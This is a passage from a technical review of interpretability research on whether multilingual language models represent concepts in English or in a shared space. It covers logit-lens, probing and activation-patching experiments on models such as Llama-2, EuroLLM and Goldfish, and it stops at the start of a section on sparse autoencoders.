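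Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-2-7B on the prompt that ends with French "fleur" and should be completed with the Chinese word. The last layer ranks that word, 花, first. But several middle layers favour the English word "flower", although the prompt contains only French and Chinese.

### Llama-2's detour through English

Wendler and colleagues used three tasks to find out how general this is. The translation task is the one in the "fleur" prompt. In the repetition task, the model copies a word in the same language. In the cloze task, it names the thing a sentence describes, such as something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

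They chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly. In other languages, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, such as "f", "fl" and "flow" for "flower". They dropped words that begin with the same token as their English translation, since that token would count for both languages.

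They also tracked two other quantities. *Entropy* measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. *Token energy* measures how much of a representation the output step can read:

E(h)² = (mean of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t) / (mean of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens)

Here uₜ is the row of U for token t. If the energy is low, most of the representation lies in directions that hardly affect the next-token scores. For translation into Chinese in the 70-billion-parameter model, the layers fall into three phases:

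| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language the lens favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

The pattern was similar in the smaller Llama-2 models and in Mistral-7B, and in translation into Estonian, which is rare in Llama-2's training data. The main exception was repetition in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspected that this was because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. But their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly, because repetition in Estonian behaved much like repetition in Chinese even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

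### A concept space tilted towards English

Wendler and colleagues think that Llama-2's middle layers represent the concept FLOWER in a space shared by all languages, and that English words lie closest to the concepts because most of the training text was English. These results also suggest another explanation, that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into English and then translates "flower" into Chinese.

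To see how this could work, suppose each vector has three numbers: the first for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second for the concept FLOWER, and the third for everything else. The output vectors are (−1, 2, 0) for "flower" and (1, 1, 0) for 花, so the English word has the larger concept number.

Suppose a middle layer holds (0, 3, 5). Its language number is 0, so it is neither English nor Chinese. But "flower" gets a score of 6 and 花 gets 3, which gives "flower" a probability of 95% if these are the only two words. If later layers change the representation to (4, 2, 0), the scores become 0 and 6, and 花 becomes the more likely word. The lens also gives "flower" 95% for (−1, 1, 5), which does lean towards English, so it can't distinguish a language-neutral concept from an English one. It also can't detect the third number, because neither output vector uses it.

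Wendler and colleagues base their interpretation mainly on the low token energy of the middle layers. If the model had simply produced the English word internally, the representation should look more like an output vector. The low energy shows that the middle layers contain much more than the word "flower", but not that the rest is a language-agnostic concept.

### English words in ordinary sentences

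*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models choose content words in a space centred on English. It studies ordinary sentences instead of single-word answers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed the English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" before the French ones appeared. It showed no English for the function words "du" and "le".

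*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* had four models write 720 sentences each and checked how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the layers before the word itself did. The average over Dutch, French, German and Mandarin was 70% for Gemma-2-27B, 68% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 50% for Aya-23-35B. Aya-23, which had the most multilingual training of the four, also had the lowest figure for any single language, 41% for Mandarin.

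Part of each percentage comes from words such as "water", which is the same in English and Dutch, so the lens can't show which language it belongs to. The same count for a third language would also help. If Spanish words appeared before Dutch ones nearly as often as English words do, English would not be special. The difference between content words and grammatical words may arise partly because some grammatical words, such as "du", have no one-word English equivalent to match. However, that can't explain a Dutch example in which "and" didn't appear before "en".

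Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote by taking the difference between two representations, such as those of "love" and "hate", and adding it to a model's representations as it wrote. These differences, called *steering vectors*, generally worked best when they came from English text, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that vectors from all languages should work equally well if the concept space were universal.

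That is evidence against a perfectly neutral space, but Wendler and colleagues don't claim that one exists. Steering with English should also work well in a shared space that is biased towards English. Or the English vectors could be more accurate, because the models saw each concept in more English contexts.

The results of another experiment by Schut and colleagues are at least as consistent with a shared space as with an English one. They blended a model's representations of the same fact in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch. This mainly changed the language of the answers, with a preference for English, and left them about as accurate as before. Schut and colleagues suggest that the two teams may also disagree because they studied different things. A model can encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes, and choosing one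 correct token is a different task from continuing an open-ended sentence.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose a broader version of the shared space, in which a model places inputs with the same meaning near each other, whether they are English, Chinese, computer code or images. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from the different senses. If one language dominates the training data, researchers can partly read the shared space in that language's words.

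If the hypothesis is right, a sentence should be more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the other language. Wu and colleagues tested this on 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs and found the largest advantage for translations in the middle layers. The hypothesis also predicts that, on Chinese text, the English version of the next word should be more likely than the Chinese version in the middle layers of an English-dominated model. In Llama-3-8B, the English version was more likely from about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the model.

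In Baichuan-2, where Chinese dominates, the pattern reversed, and English text passed through layers that favoured Chinese. BLOOM, which had a more balanced mix of languages, had no clear inner language. The lens mostly showed symbols with no obvious meaning, although the model still represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences. A model can therefore represent translations similarly even when the lens doesn't show English or any other language in the middle layers.

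The other kinds of data also make "thinking in English" seem too narrow a description. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers gave a fairly high probability to "and", as if continuing a list in ordinary prose. In LLaVA, a model that takes in images, the token nearest to the representation of a plain coloured patch was often the colour's English name. The model can't have translated the patch from another language, so the English word labels a representation that images and text share.

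Wu and colleagues also used steering vectors. Adding the difference between "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as effectively as adding the difference between the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. This fits a universal space better than Schut and colleagues' result does, but the tests differ in difficulty, because making a text more positive is easier than making it contain a particular word.

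### How the training mix changes the inner language

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared three models of similar size with different training data in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* Aya-23-8B was trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages, Llama-3.1-8B was trained mostly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is Llama-2 with further training on Chinese. They tested the models on 54 word-translation tasks among 13 languages, using the word list from Dumas and colleagues.

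In translation from English to Chinese, Llama-3.1 favoured English until its last layers. In Aya-23, several languages appeared around layers 20 to 27 of 32, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Across all tasks, the probabilities differed significantly between Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 for 8 of the 13 languages. Balanced training had reduced the advantage of English, but English was still the strongest language in Aya-23.

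Trinley and colleagues take the Japanese tokens as a sign that Aya-23 draws on related languages. A simpler explanation is that Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the lens may count one token for both. Their Chinese-LLaMA-2 example is also ambiguous. Chinese dominated most layers when the model translated from English to Chinese, but that could be because of its extra training in Chinese or because the answer was in Chinese. A task such as translating French to German would separate the two explanations.

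*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) compares three more closely related models: the original Qwen-3-8B, a version trained further on Japanese text, and a third that also learned to write its reasoning in Japanese. On science questions in English, the original shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two. Those two looked alike until the last few layers, where one shifted towards English tokens and the other towards non-English tokens. Further training can therefore change the apparent language of the middle layers, and two models with similar middle layers can still write in different languages. Jinnai counted tokens only as English or non-English because the lens could not reliably separate Japanese from Chinese.

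### What the logit lens misses

The lens can only show tokens in the model's vocabulary. It can't show a concept that takes a phrase to express, and it shows most Estonian words only by their first pieces. Adding up the probabilities of the possible first tokens helps, but "f" could begin "fruit" as well as "flower". This limitation favours English because vocabularies such as Llama-2's contain whole tokens for many more English words than Russian ones. If a concept's name is one token in English but five in Estonian, the concept is easier to recognise in English, wherever the model represents it.

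The lens also assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output. The model learned U for its last layer, and an earlier layer could represent FLOWER in directions that U doesn't read. The near-uniform probabilities in the first half of Llama-2 therefore don't show that the concept is missing there.

The *tuned lens* tries to solve this by learning a correction for each layer:

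z = U · norm(Aⱼ · h(n, j) + bⱼ)

Researchers choose the matrix Aⱼ and the vector bⱼ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Wendler and colleagues decided against this correction because it could learn to turn "flower" in a middle layer into the answer 花, which would hide the English stage they were looking for.

Finally, the lens provides only observational evidence. A model could have "flower" as its most likely middle-layer token and still reach 花 without using it. Wendler and colleagues add that the lens can't show information that a layer holds for later calculations rather than for predicting the next word.

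### Three ways to read the same layers

If the choice of method matters this much, different methods should give different inner languages for the same representations. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested this in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* on up to 12 models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages.

They began with copy, cloze and translation prompts like those of Wendler and colleagues. For each candidate language, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right answer, which gives a score s(ℓ) for language ℓ. They then turned the scores into shares and calculated their entropy:

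q(ℓ) = s(ℓ) / Σₘ s(m), H = −Σ q(ℓ) × log q(ℓ)

This *language entropy* is low when one language dominates and high when several have similar shares. But the shares alone can be misleading. If the English answer has a probability of 0.0002 and the French one 0.0001, with no other candidates, English gets a share of 67% even though both words are very improbable. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also report the entropy over the whole vocabulary, which is high when the layer has no clear prediction.

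In all three tasks, the languages appeared mainly in the later layers. The signal was sharpest for copying, where the answer is already in the prompt, and weaker for cloze prompts, where the model has to find the concept first. In translation between languages other than English, Llama-2-7B often kept a high probability for the English word. Aya-23-8B did this less, and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, did it least. This agrees with the studies of training mix. However, Bayazit and colleagues, unlike Wendler and colleagues, included words that begin with the same token in English and the target language, so some of the probability counts for both languages.

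They next used ordinary sentences and exam questions, which have no fixed list of right answers. For these, they compared three methods:

| Method | What it measures | Result in the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The language of short texts generated from a middle layer | Much more English |
| Tuned lens | The same, after a correction trained on the final output | Mostly the language of the task |
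| Gaussian probe | Which language's usual representations this one resembles | More of the task's language and less English |

The Gaussian probe doesn't use the output step. For each layer, Bayazit and colleagues described the representations of up to 100 texts per language by their average and spread. They then calculated how likely a new representation was to come from each language. Compared with the logit lens, the probe showed languages mixing earlier in the model and less English. The difference was large in Llama-3.1, where the probe already favoured the language of the question in layers that appeared strongly English with the logit lens.

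So the logit lens exaggerates English when it is taken as a measure of everything in a representation. But it doesn't produce the whole effect, because the Gaussian probe also showed a temporary shift towards English in Aya-23 and some shifts towards it in Llama-2. In Apertus, nearly all the shifts were towards other languages. Bayazit and colleagues don't estimate how much of the apparent English comes from the lens. They say their comparison can't determine which method is right, because nobody can observe the inner language directly.

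They conclude that the methods measure different aspects of multilingual processing. They could follow two model families, OLMo-2 and Apertus, through training, and the two methods rarely agreed at any stage. Instruction training and the subject of the questions made little difference.

Wendler and colleagues' original position is consistent with most of this. They already wrote that the middle layers hold much that the lens can't detect, including information about the target language. A representation could encode French as the language of the text and also FLOWER as a concept closest to an English word. The Gaussian probe would then identify French, while the logit lens would show "flower". The new results are a bigger problem for anyone who uses the share of English in the lens's output to measure how much of a model's processing takes place in English.

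The Gaussian probe is also biased. It is fitted to representations of French text, so it can detect the script or tokens of a French prompt regardless of what the model is doing with the concept. The tuned lens is biased towards the final language for the reason Wendler and colleagues gave. Agreement between any two of these methods would be more informative than a high score on one.

### What survives of the three-stage account

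Many researchers summarise multilingual processing in three stages. As Körner and colleagues describe it, a model maps the input language into a shared concept space, processes the concepts there, and maps the result into the output language.

The strict version, in which the middle stage contains no language, is wrong for at least some models. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) examined Llama 3.2 1B with 400,000 parallel sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. For each layer, they calculated the average representation of each language and checked which average each sentence was closest to. In layers 1, 8 and 16 of the model's 16 layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. Sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana",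 fell between the two groups in most layers.

Martins and Dunn conclude that language organises every layer more than content does. Their method supports only part of this. An average over hundreds of thousands of sentences retains little specific content, so a sentence's distance from that average depends heavily on its language and almost not at all on its meaning. A layer can still encode both language and meaning, as in the invented model in the ABX test. They also averaged over all tokens of a sentence, which keeps much of the surface form.

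The order of the stages has better support, including a causal test. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took texts that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the representation at the prompt's last position from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the representation from a successful run on a different text.

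In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying a representation from a run with English as the target began to switch the output to English at about layers 15 and 16. The control worked just as well, so the copied representation supplied the language, not the content of the text. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On four-option reading questions, accuracy rose from 22% to 71% between layers 16 and 17 when the representation came from the same question in another language. When it came from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice between closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came at about layer 24, but the intervention rarely changed the language at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B showed the same order at different depths.

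Qian and Scherrer interpret the first step as an English default that precedes content. If they are right, some of the English that the lens shows may be a provisional choice of output language rather than the language in which the model represents concepts. But the representations that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch by itself shows only that this request can be transferred early. It doesn't show that the model would choose English without the request. The experiment also changed only the last position, so it shows when content becomes usable there. The model may have worked out the concept earlier, at the position of the word itself.

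The late move towards the output language is the best-supported part of the three-stage account, since it appears with the logit lens in several model families and fits the patching results. A middle stage with shared content is also well supported, as long as the account allows that stage to keep information about language and to resemble English more or less closely depending on the training data. The first stage is the least certain because the logit lens gives almost no readable output there, so it can't show when the model moves from representing "fleur" as a French word to representing the concept of a flower.

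## Moving a concept from one translation into another

In activation patching, researchers copy a representation from one run of a model into another and see how the answer changes. This can show whether the model uses the representation, which similarity scores and the logit lens can't show.

### BOOK in place of LEMON

Dumas and colleagues first ran this experiment on Llama-2-7B. Each of their prompts lists five words with their translations and stops just before the sixth translation. The *source prompt*, which supplies the representation, translates BOOK from German into Italian. It ends with this line:

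Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "

The *target prompt*, which receives the representation, translates LEMON from French into Chinese:

Français: "citron" - 中文: "

Without any intervention, the right answers are "libro" and 柠檬. The experiment has five steps:

1. Run the source prompt and save the representation at its last position after each layer.
2. Run the target prompt as far as layer j.
3. Replace the representation at its last position with the saved one from the same layer: h_target(last, j) ← h_source(last, j).
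4. Let the remaining layers run, and record the probabilities of the next token.
5. Repeat this for every layer and for 200 pairs of prompts.

The two prompts differ in both concept and output language, so there are four possible answers. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and the most likely answer depended on which one the researchers patched:

| Patched layer | Answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
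|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | limone (lemon, Italian) | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 17–31 | libro (book, Italian) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model determines the output language before the concept. At layer 14, for example, the last position already encodes Italian as the output language, but not yet the concept BOOK. After the patch, later layers use attention to retrieve the concept from "citron", and the model outputs the Italian word for lemon.

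The lack of any effect before layer 12 could mean that the last position doesn't yet hold anything specific to the translation. To check this, the researchers used source prompts that paired random words in random languages, so the model had no translation task to infer. Patching layers 0 to 11 still didn't lower the probability of the right answer. When they left out the examples, the probability began to fall at layer 4. In the early layers, the last position therefore seems to hold little more than a marker that the answer goes there.

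The order of language and concept varies. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, the peak for "limone" was smaller, which suggests that the two steps overlap more. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) used similar patching on factual questions, and Dumas and colleagues report that it found the opposite order. In the sentence translations that Qian and Scherrer studied, a switch to English came just before the content. But a switch to Chinese or Hindi occurred in fewer than half of the texts, and mostly came several layers after the content.

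### Separable or entangled

The first experiment never produced the fourth possible answer, 书, which combines the concept from the source prompt with the language of the target prompt. By the time the last position holds BOOK, it also holds the choice of Italian. Dumas and colleagues saw two ways to explain their results:

- **Separable.** The model represents the concept and the language independently, so either can change without the other.
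- **Entangled.** The model represents "German BOOK" as a unit, and needs a different procedure for each pair of languages to translate it.

If the two are separable, the representation of "Buch" could be a simple sum:

z(BOOK, German) = z(BOOK) + z(German)

Here the two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, so changing one leaves the other alone. If they are entangled, no such split exists.

To get the fourth answer, the researchers patched the word itself instead of the end of the prompt, replacing the representation at the last token of "citron" with the one at the last token of "Buch". The end of a word is a sensible place to look for its meaning, since Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads in Llama-2-7B that attend to the end of a word when the model copies the word as a whole. Dumas and colleagues also patched every layer from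 j to the end, because the prompt's last position collects the concept over several layers and could otherwise still pick up LEMON.

With this patch, the model gave 书 a very high probability when j was from 0 to 15. Starting the patch later did not work, because LEMON had already reached the last position. The concept had changed while the output language stayed the same, the reverse of what happened at layers 12 to 16 in the first experiment. However, the same result is possible if concept and language are entangled, because the model could recognise "German BOOK" and apply a German-to-Chinese procedure, even though the examples in the prompt are French.

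### Averaging one concept over several languages

To decide between the two explanations, Dumas and colleagues replaced the single German source with an average over k languages. If the sum above is right, the average is

(1/k) × Σᵢ z(BOOK, ℓᵢ) = z(BOOK) + (1/k) × Σᵢ z(ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the language of the i-th source word. The concept part survives unchanged, and only the language part becomes a blend. If concept and language are entangled, the average is a blend of "German BOOK", "Dutch BOOK" and so on, and none of the model's translation procedures should fit it well.

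The source words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the source prompts translated them into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The target prompt still translated from French to Chinese. The right Chinese words had a higher probability with the average than with the single German source. Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and the deliberately multilingual Aya-23-8B showed the same improvement.

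As a control, the researchers averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words, but this did not improve the results. The benefit of averaging over languages therefore does not seem to come simply from smoothing out accidents of individual prompts. The researchers suggest that averaging over languages works like a majority vote. The model may map the word for a concept poorly in one language, and the other languages correct the error.

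If so, the simple sum leaves something out. When z(BOOK) is exactly the same in every language, there are no errors in it for a vote to correct. A third term would account for them:

z(BOOK, German) = z(BOOK) + z(German) + e(BOOK, German)

Here e is whatever is specific to a word in one language, such as a second meaning. All German prompts for BOOK share it, so averaging over those prompts doesn't remove it. Each of the five languages has a different e. If these are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their average is 1/√5, or about 45%, as long as each one. This would explain both the improvement and the failed control, but it would also mean that concept and language are only mostly separable. Dumas and colleagues leave open whether the two are entangled in subtler ways.

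A successful average is also weaker evidence against entanglement than it seems. If the five representations of BOOK had nothing in common, and were perpendicular to each other and equally long, their average would still have a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. Since a transformer rescales its representations before it uses them, a later layer that detects "German BOOK" might still respond to the average. But the average should then do worse than a good single source, so the fact that it does better is stronger evidence against entanglement than the fact that it works.

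The five source languages in the average included Chinese, the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model then had to produce. The single source used for comparison was German. If a Chinese source alone works better than a German one, that could explain part of the improvement. Comparing the average with the best of the five single sources would have been a harder test.

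### Writing definitions from an averaged concept

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether a model could use an averaged representation for a task other than translation. They wrote prompts that list words with their definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and end with a word that has no definition. At that word's last token, they inserted the averaged representation of a different concept, then let the model write the definition.

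They used a separate model to score how close each definition was in meaning to BabelNet's. With a patched representation, Llama-2-7B wrote definitions at least as good as those it wrote with the word itself in the prompt. Averaging across languages worked slightly better than using a word from a single language. The source prompts for the English definitions contained no English words. Results were similar whether the representations came from translation prompts or definition prompts.

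A model could not do this task with only a list of memorized word pairs. It has to get from the representation to other things it associates with the concept, which is closer to what a conceptual role theorist means by meaning. The score is fairly forgiving, though, because a definition of ANT that describes some other small insect would probably still be quite similar to the right one.

### Could one language carry the average?

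An average over several languages could succeed mainly because of one of them, most likely English in models trained mostly on English text. To control for this in their experiments on EuroLLM-1.7B, Körner and colleagues used the averaging method but left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They patched from layer 10 of 24 onwards.

In one of their examples, the target prompt translates "triomphe" (triumph) from French into English, and the patch succeeds if the model writes "curtain" instead. They compared four settings:

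| Setting | Where CURTAIN comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average without English | 42 prompts, such as Finnish "verho" into Polish and Polish "zasłona" into Spanish | As accurate as no patching or better, for most language pairs |
| English only | "curtain" in a prompt for copying English words | Best at first when the output is English; equal to the average or worse when it is Chinese or Russian |
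| Same language pair | "rideau" in another French-to-English prompt | Equal to no patching or worse |
| No patching | The model simply translates "rideau" | Baseline |

Chinese and Russian output are a better test of whether English dominates than English output, where the English source is the word the model has to write. If English carried the concept, an English source should have done better for Chinese and Russian output than an average that excluded English, but it didn't. This surprised Körner and colleagues, who expected both languages to be well aligned with English.

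The comparison is cleaner for Russian output than for Chinese, because the average used for Chinese output still included Cantonese words, which share many characters with Mandarin ones. Cantonese was one of the six remaining source languages and supplied a sixth of the source words.

The English control may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Its source prompts only required copying, so the model may have represented the spelling of "curtain" more strongly than its meaning. English words can lead to better answers than the control suggests, since EuroLLM translated them into Chinese and Russian at least as well without patching as in any patched setting. An English-to-Polish source prompt would have been fairer because it requires translation, like the prompts in the average.

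By layer 10, EuroLLM may have moved the Finnish and Polish words towards the region it uses for English ones, even though the prompts contain no English. Wendler and colleagues proposed a shared space tilted towards English in this way, and this experiment can't distinguish it from a neutral one. The experiment does make it unlikely that the average succeeds only because it contains an English word. Its success could still depend mostly on another language, and leaving out one language at a time would show whether any single one is necessary.

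The answer may also depend on the model. Körner and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-7B, whose English training corpus contains some other languages by accident. The average worked too, but the English source was generally better, especially early in training. In Apertus-8B, whose training data covers 1,811 languages, the difference was much smaller. Both tests used English output, so the English source had the same advantage as before.

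### How early the sharing appears

A model might start with a separate set of concepts for each language and merge them later. To test this, Körner and colleagues patched all 26 saved versions of EuroLLM with the same 256 pairs of concepts each time. From early on, the average matched or beat unpatched translation for most language pairs. It also stayed close to the English-only setting throughout, which the researchers take as a sign that concepts specific to one language don't come long before shared ones.

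However, the first saved version had already processed about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total, so a brief stage with separate concepts could have ended before then. The first available version of Apertus had processed 210 billion tokens, and patching already worked about as well as it ever would. Matching the unpatched score is also easier when that score is low. Early versions of EuroLLM tended to copy, and an average of Finnish and Polish words gives the model no English or French word to copy.

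The output language affected the results more than the input language did. Patching improved accuracy most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. The input language matters less because the patch replaces much of what the model has computed from the input word. The exception was Swahili, which isn't in EuroLLM's training data. Accuracy fluctuated much more with Swahili inputs than with inputs in other languages.

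In the same-pair setting, the patched model was often less accurate than the unpatched one, even though both had the same task and the same word to translate. The patch replaces only the last token of a word, so earlier pieces of "triomphe" could still influence the answer. Patching scores may therefore understate how much of a concept the languages share.

EuroLLM's translations improved again in the last tenth of training, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. At that point its developers added texts translated into several languages, whereas earlier parallel text had mostly paired one language with English. Körner and colleagues think this helped align the languages. But the share of high-quality text such as books and Wikipedia rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

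### Better scores without better translation

Körner and colleagues examined the answers that native speakers had labelled and found that some of the gains from patching did not come from a clearer version of the concept.

The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. EuroLLM translated it as "avocado", but the answer in the word list was "attorney". With the averaged patch, the model answered "attorney" and was scored as correct. But the patched model had an easier task, because most other languages have separate words for the two meanings, and averaging over those languages removes the ambiguity. Similarly, the patch changed the translation of the Spanish word "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow". Both translations are correct, so whether the change counts as an improvement depends on which one the list contains.

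Patching also helps by discouraging copying. The model translated French "tour" as "tour" without the patch and as "tower" with it. It may have been able to translate the word all along, but copied it because "tour" is also an English word.

These cases also affect how to interpret the improvement Dumas and colleagues found. A German source word such as "Schloss", which means both castle and lock, can be ambiguous too. Adding other languages would then raise the score by showing which meaning is intended, even if the model already represented each meaning perfectly well. This is a reason not to use the size of the improvement to measure how good the shared representation is, but it isn't evidence against shared representations, since the model still has to turn a meaning taken from several languages into a word in another.

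The remaining wrong answers were often close, such as "drink" for "liquor" and "dress" for "skirt". In every setting the speakers labelled, partly right answers outnumbered those that were simply wrong. Answers were more often too general than too specific, as expected if the patch carried only a rough version of the concept. Rare words were the hardest, and for the rarest concepts patching led to more errors than ordinary translation from French or Spanish, so the averages for these words were probably poor.

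### How training data changes the result

In the EuroLLM experiments, many features of the training data varied together. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed one of them in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English and one other language. In one version of the training data, each English document began with a one-sentence summary in the other language. A second version had the same summaries as separate documents, and a third had no summaries.

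They then patched a word from a copying prompt into a translation prompt and counted how often the model wrote the translation of the patched word. In one example, the Japanese word for "cat" replaces the Japanese word for "region", and the right answer is "cat". The figures are percentages of 768 prompt pairs, averaged over patches that start at layers 0 to 14 of 24:

| Direction | No summaries | Separate summaries | Summaries attached |
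|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English | 39.8 | 37.2 | 58.8 |
| English to Japanese | 18.6 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
| Hindi to English | 52.7 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| English to Hindi | 36.3 | 24.1 | 46.4 |
| Bengali to English | 37.3 | 29.7 | 46.1 |
| English to Bengali | 5.4 | 1.3 | 15.4 |

The versions with separate and attached summaries had the same text, so the difference between them must come from its arrangement or from chance variation between training runs. The attached summaries did better in all six directions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Putting the same content in two languages within one document seems to help a model connect them. Concepts were also much easier to move into English than out of it. However, the rates for Bengali output are too low because 30% to 40% of those answers hit the ten-token limit before they were complete.

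Wang and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how well concepts align between languages, but their test is less strict than the averaging experiments. The patched word and the word it replaces are in the same language, so a model with a purely Japanese representation of CAT could pass if it had learned to translate from Japanese to English. Any training that improves translation should therefore raise the score, even if it doesn't make the representations more language-agnostic.

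### Beyond single nouns

Most of these results concern single nouns. A noun names much the same thing in any sentence, whereas the meaning of a verb such as "run" depends more on the words around it. The models are also small. Most have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest is Llama-2-70B, from 2023.

Qian and Scherrer's experiments on whole sentences support part of the separable account. Besides copying representations, they calculated the average difference between representations from runs with English output and runs with another output language, and added this same vector to every text's representation. In Gemma-3-4B, this switched the output to English about as well as copying a full representation. Language therefore behaves like a separate term in a sum, at least for the choice of English.

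Even copying the full representation rarely switched the output between closely related languages. It changed Norwegian to Swedish in at most 12% of texts, and Ukrainian to Russian in at most 8%. The choice between such languages may depend on other positions in the prompt, or on several layers at once. The clearest test of the simple sum has therefore succeeded only for a large difference, between English and other languages.

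### Concepts from a model that knows only English

Each of these models learned its languages together, so bilingual pages, shared spellings or shared parameters could have produced its shared concepts. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, removed all three by moving concepts between separate models. They used the Goldfish family, in which each model has 125 million parameters and learns a single language from about 1,000 megabytes of text. In a sample of the training text for the nine main languages, at most 0.1% of the lines in any non-English corpus were in English.

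Since separately trained models need a mapping between them, the researchers fitted a Procrustes rotation for each layer, using several thousand sentences and their translations. The experiment from English to German then works as follows:

1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and save the representations at "France".
2. Rotate them to fit the German model.
3. Run the German model on the same sentence in German about another country, such as Spain.
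4. Replace the representations at the country's name with the rotated ones, from layer j onwards.
5. Check whether "Paris" has become more likely than it was without the patch.

The 30 countries form 870 ordered pairs. The rotated English representation raised the probability of the source country's capital in 85% of them. A representation from the German model itself did so in 98%, and random noise with the same average and spread as the English representations did so in about 50%. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated representations succeeded in 66% to 85% of pairs, and each model's own representations succeeded in 76% to 98%.

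Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction, but the test behind their 85% figure doesn't require a flip. If the patch raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.1% to 0.2% while "Madrid" stays at 60%, the pair counts as a success. They also mention a stricter test, in which the source country's capital has to gain more than the original one. They used it to reject a mapping that was more flexible than a rotation and had raised the probability of both capitals.

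The 85% is also slightly inflated because the researchers chose each language's starting layer after seeing which one worked best. With the start fixed at layer 2, the German figure for the rotated representation was 79.7%, still far above the 48.5% for noise. The figure for the model's own representation was 97.6%.

Noise isn't an ideal control, though. Unlike noise, a rotated representation of any country still indicates that the sentence is about a country, which alone might make several capitals more likely once "Spain" is gone. A better control, similar to Qian and Scherrer's, would be to insert the representation of a third country, such as Italy, and see whether "Paris" still becomes more likely.

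The same rotations also worked for six other kinds of fact without further fitting. For cities and their countries, the rotated representation succeeded in 74.7% of pairs, compared with 43.3% for noise. For countries and their continents, the figures were 53.3% and 5.3%, so noise doesn't always give a score near 50%. The differences were less certain for authors, composers and inventors, which had at most 132 pairs.

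Neither model was trained on the other's language, but the rotation depended on translated sentences, some of which may have contained names such as "France" and "Frankreich". Still, a rotation can only work if the two models' representations are already arranged in much the same way. Shared tokens during training can't have caused this similarity, because the models share neither a vocabulary nor any parameters. The more likely cause is that English and German texts describe largely the same world, including the relation between Paris and France.

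Without the rotation, the English representations did worse than noise, so the German model couldn't use them directly, even though the two models have a similar layout. In EuroLLM and Llama-2, patching between languages needs no rotation. Training one model on several languages may therefore matter mainly because it puts their concepts in the same place.

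## Finding internal components that several languages share

Activation patching moves a whole representation, which is a list of several thousand numbers. It can show that the list carries the concept BOOK, but not which part of the list does. To find that part, researchers break representations into *features*, components that ideally each respond to one kind of content, and check which features are active in more than one language.

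### Breaking a representation into features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list:

a = f(W₁ · h + b₁), h ≈ W₂ · a + b₂

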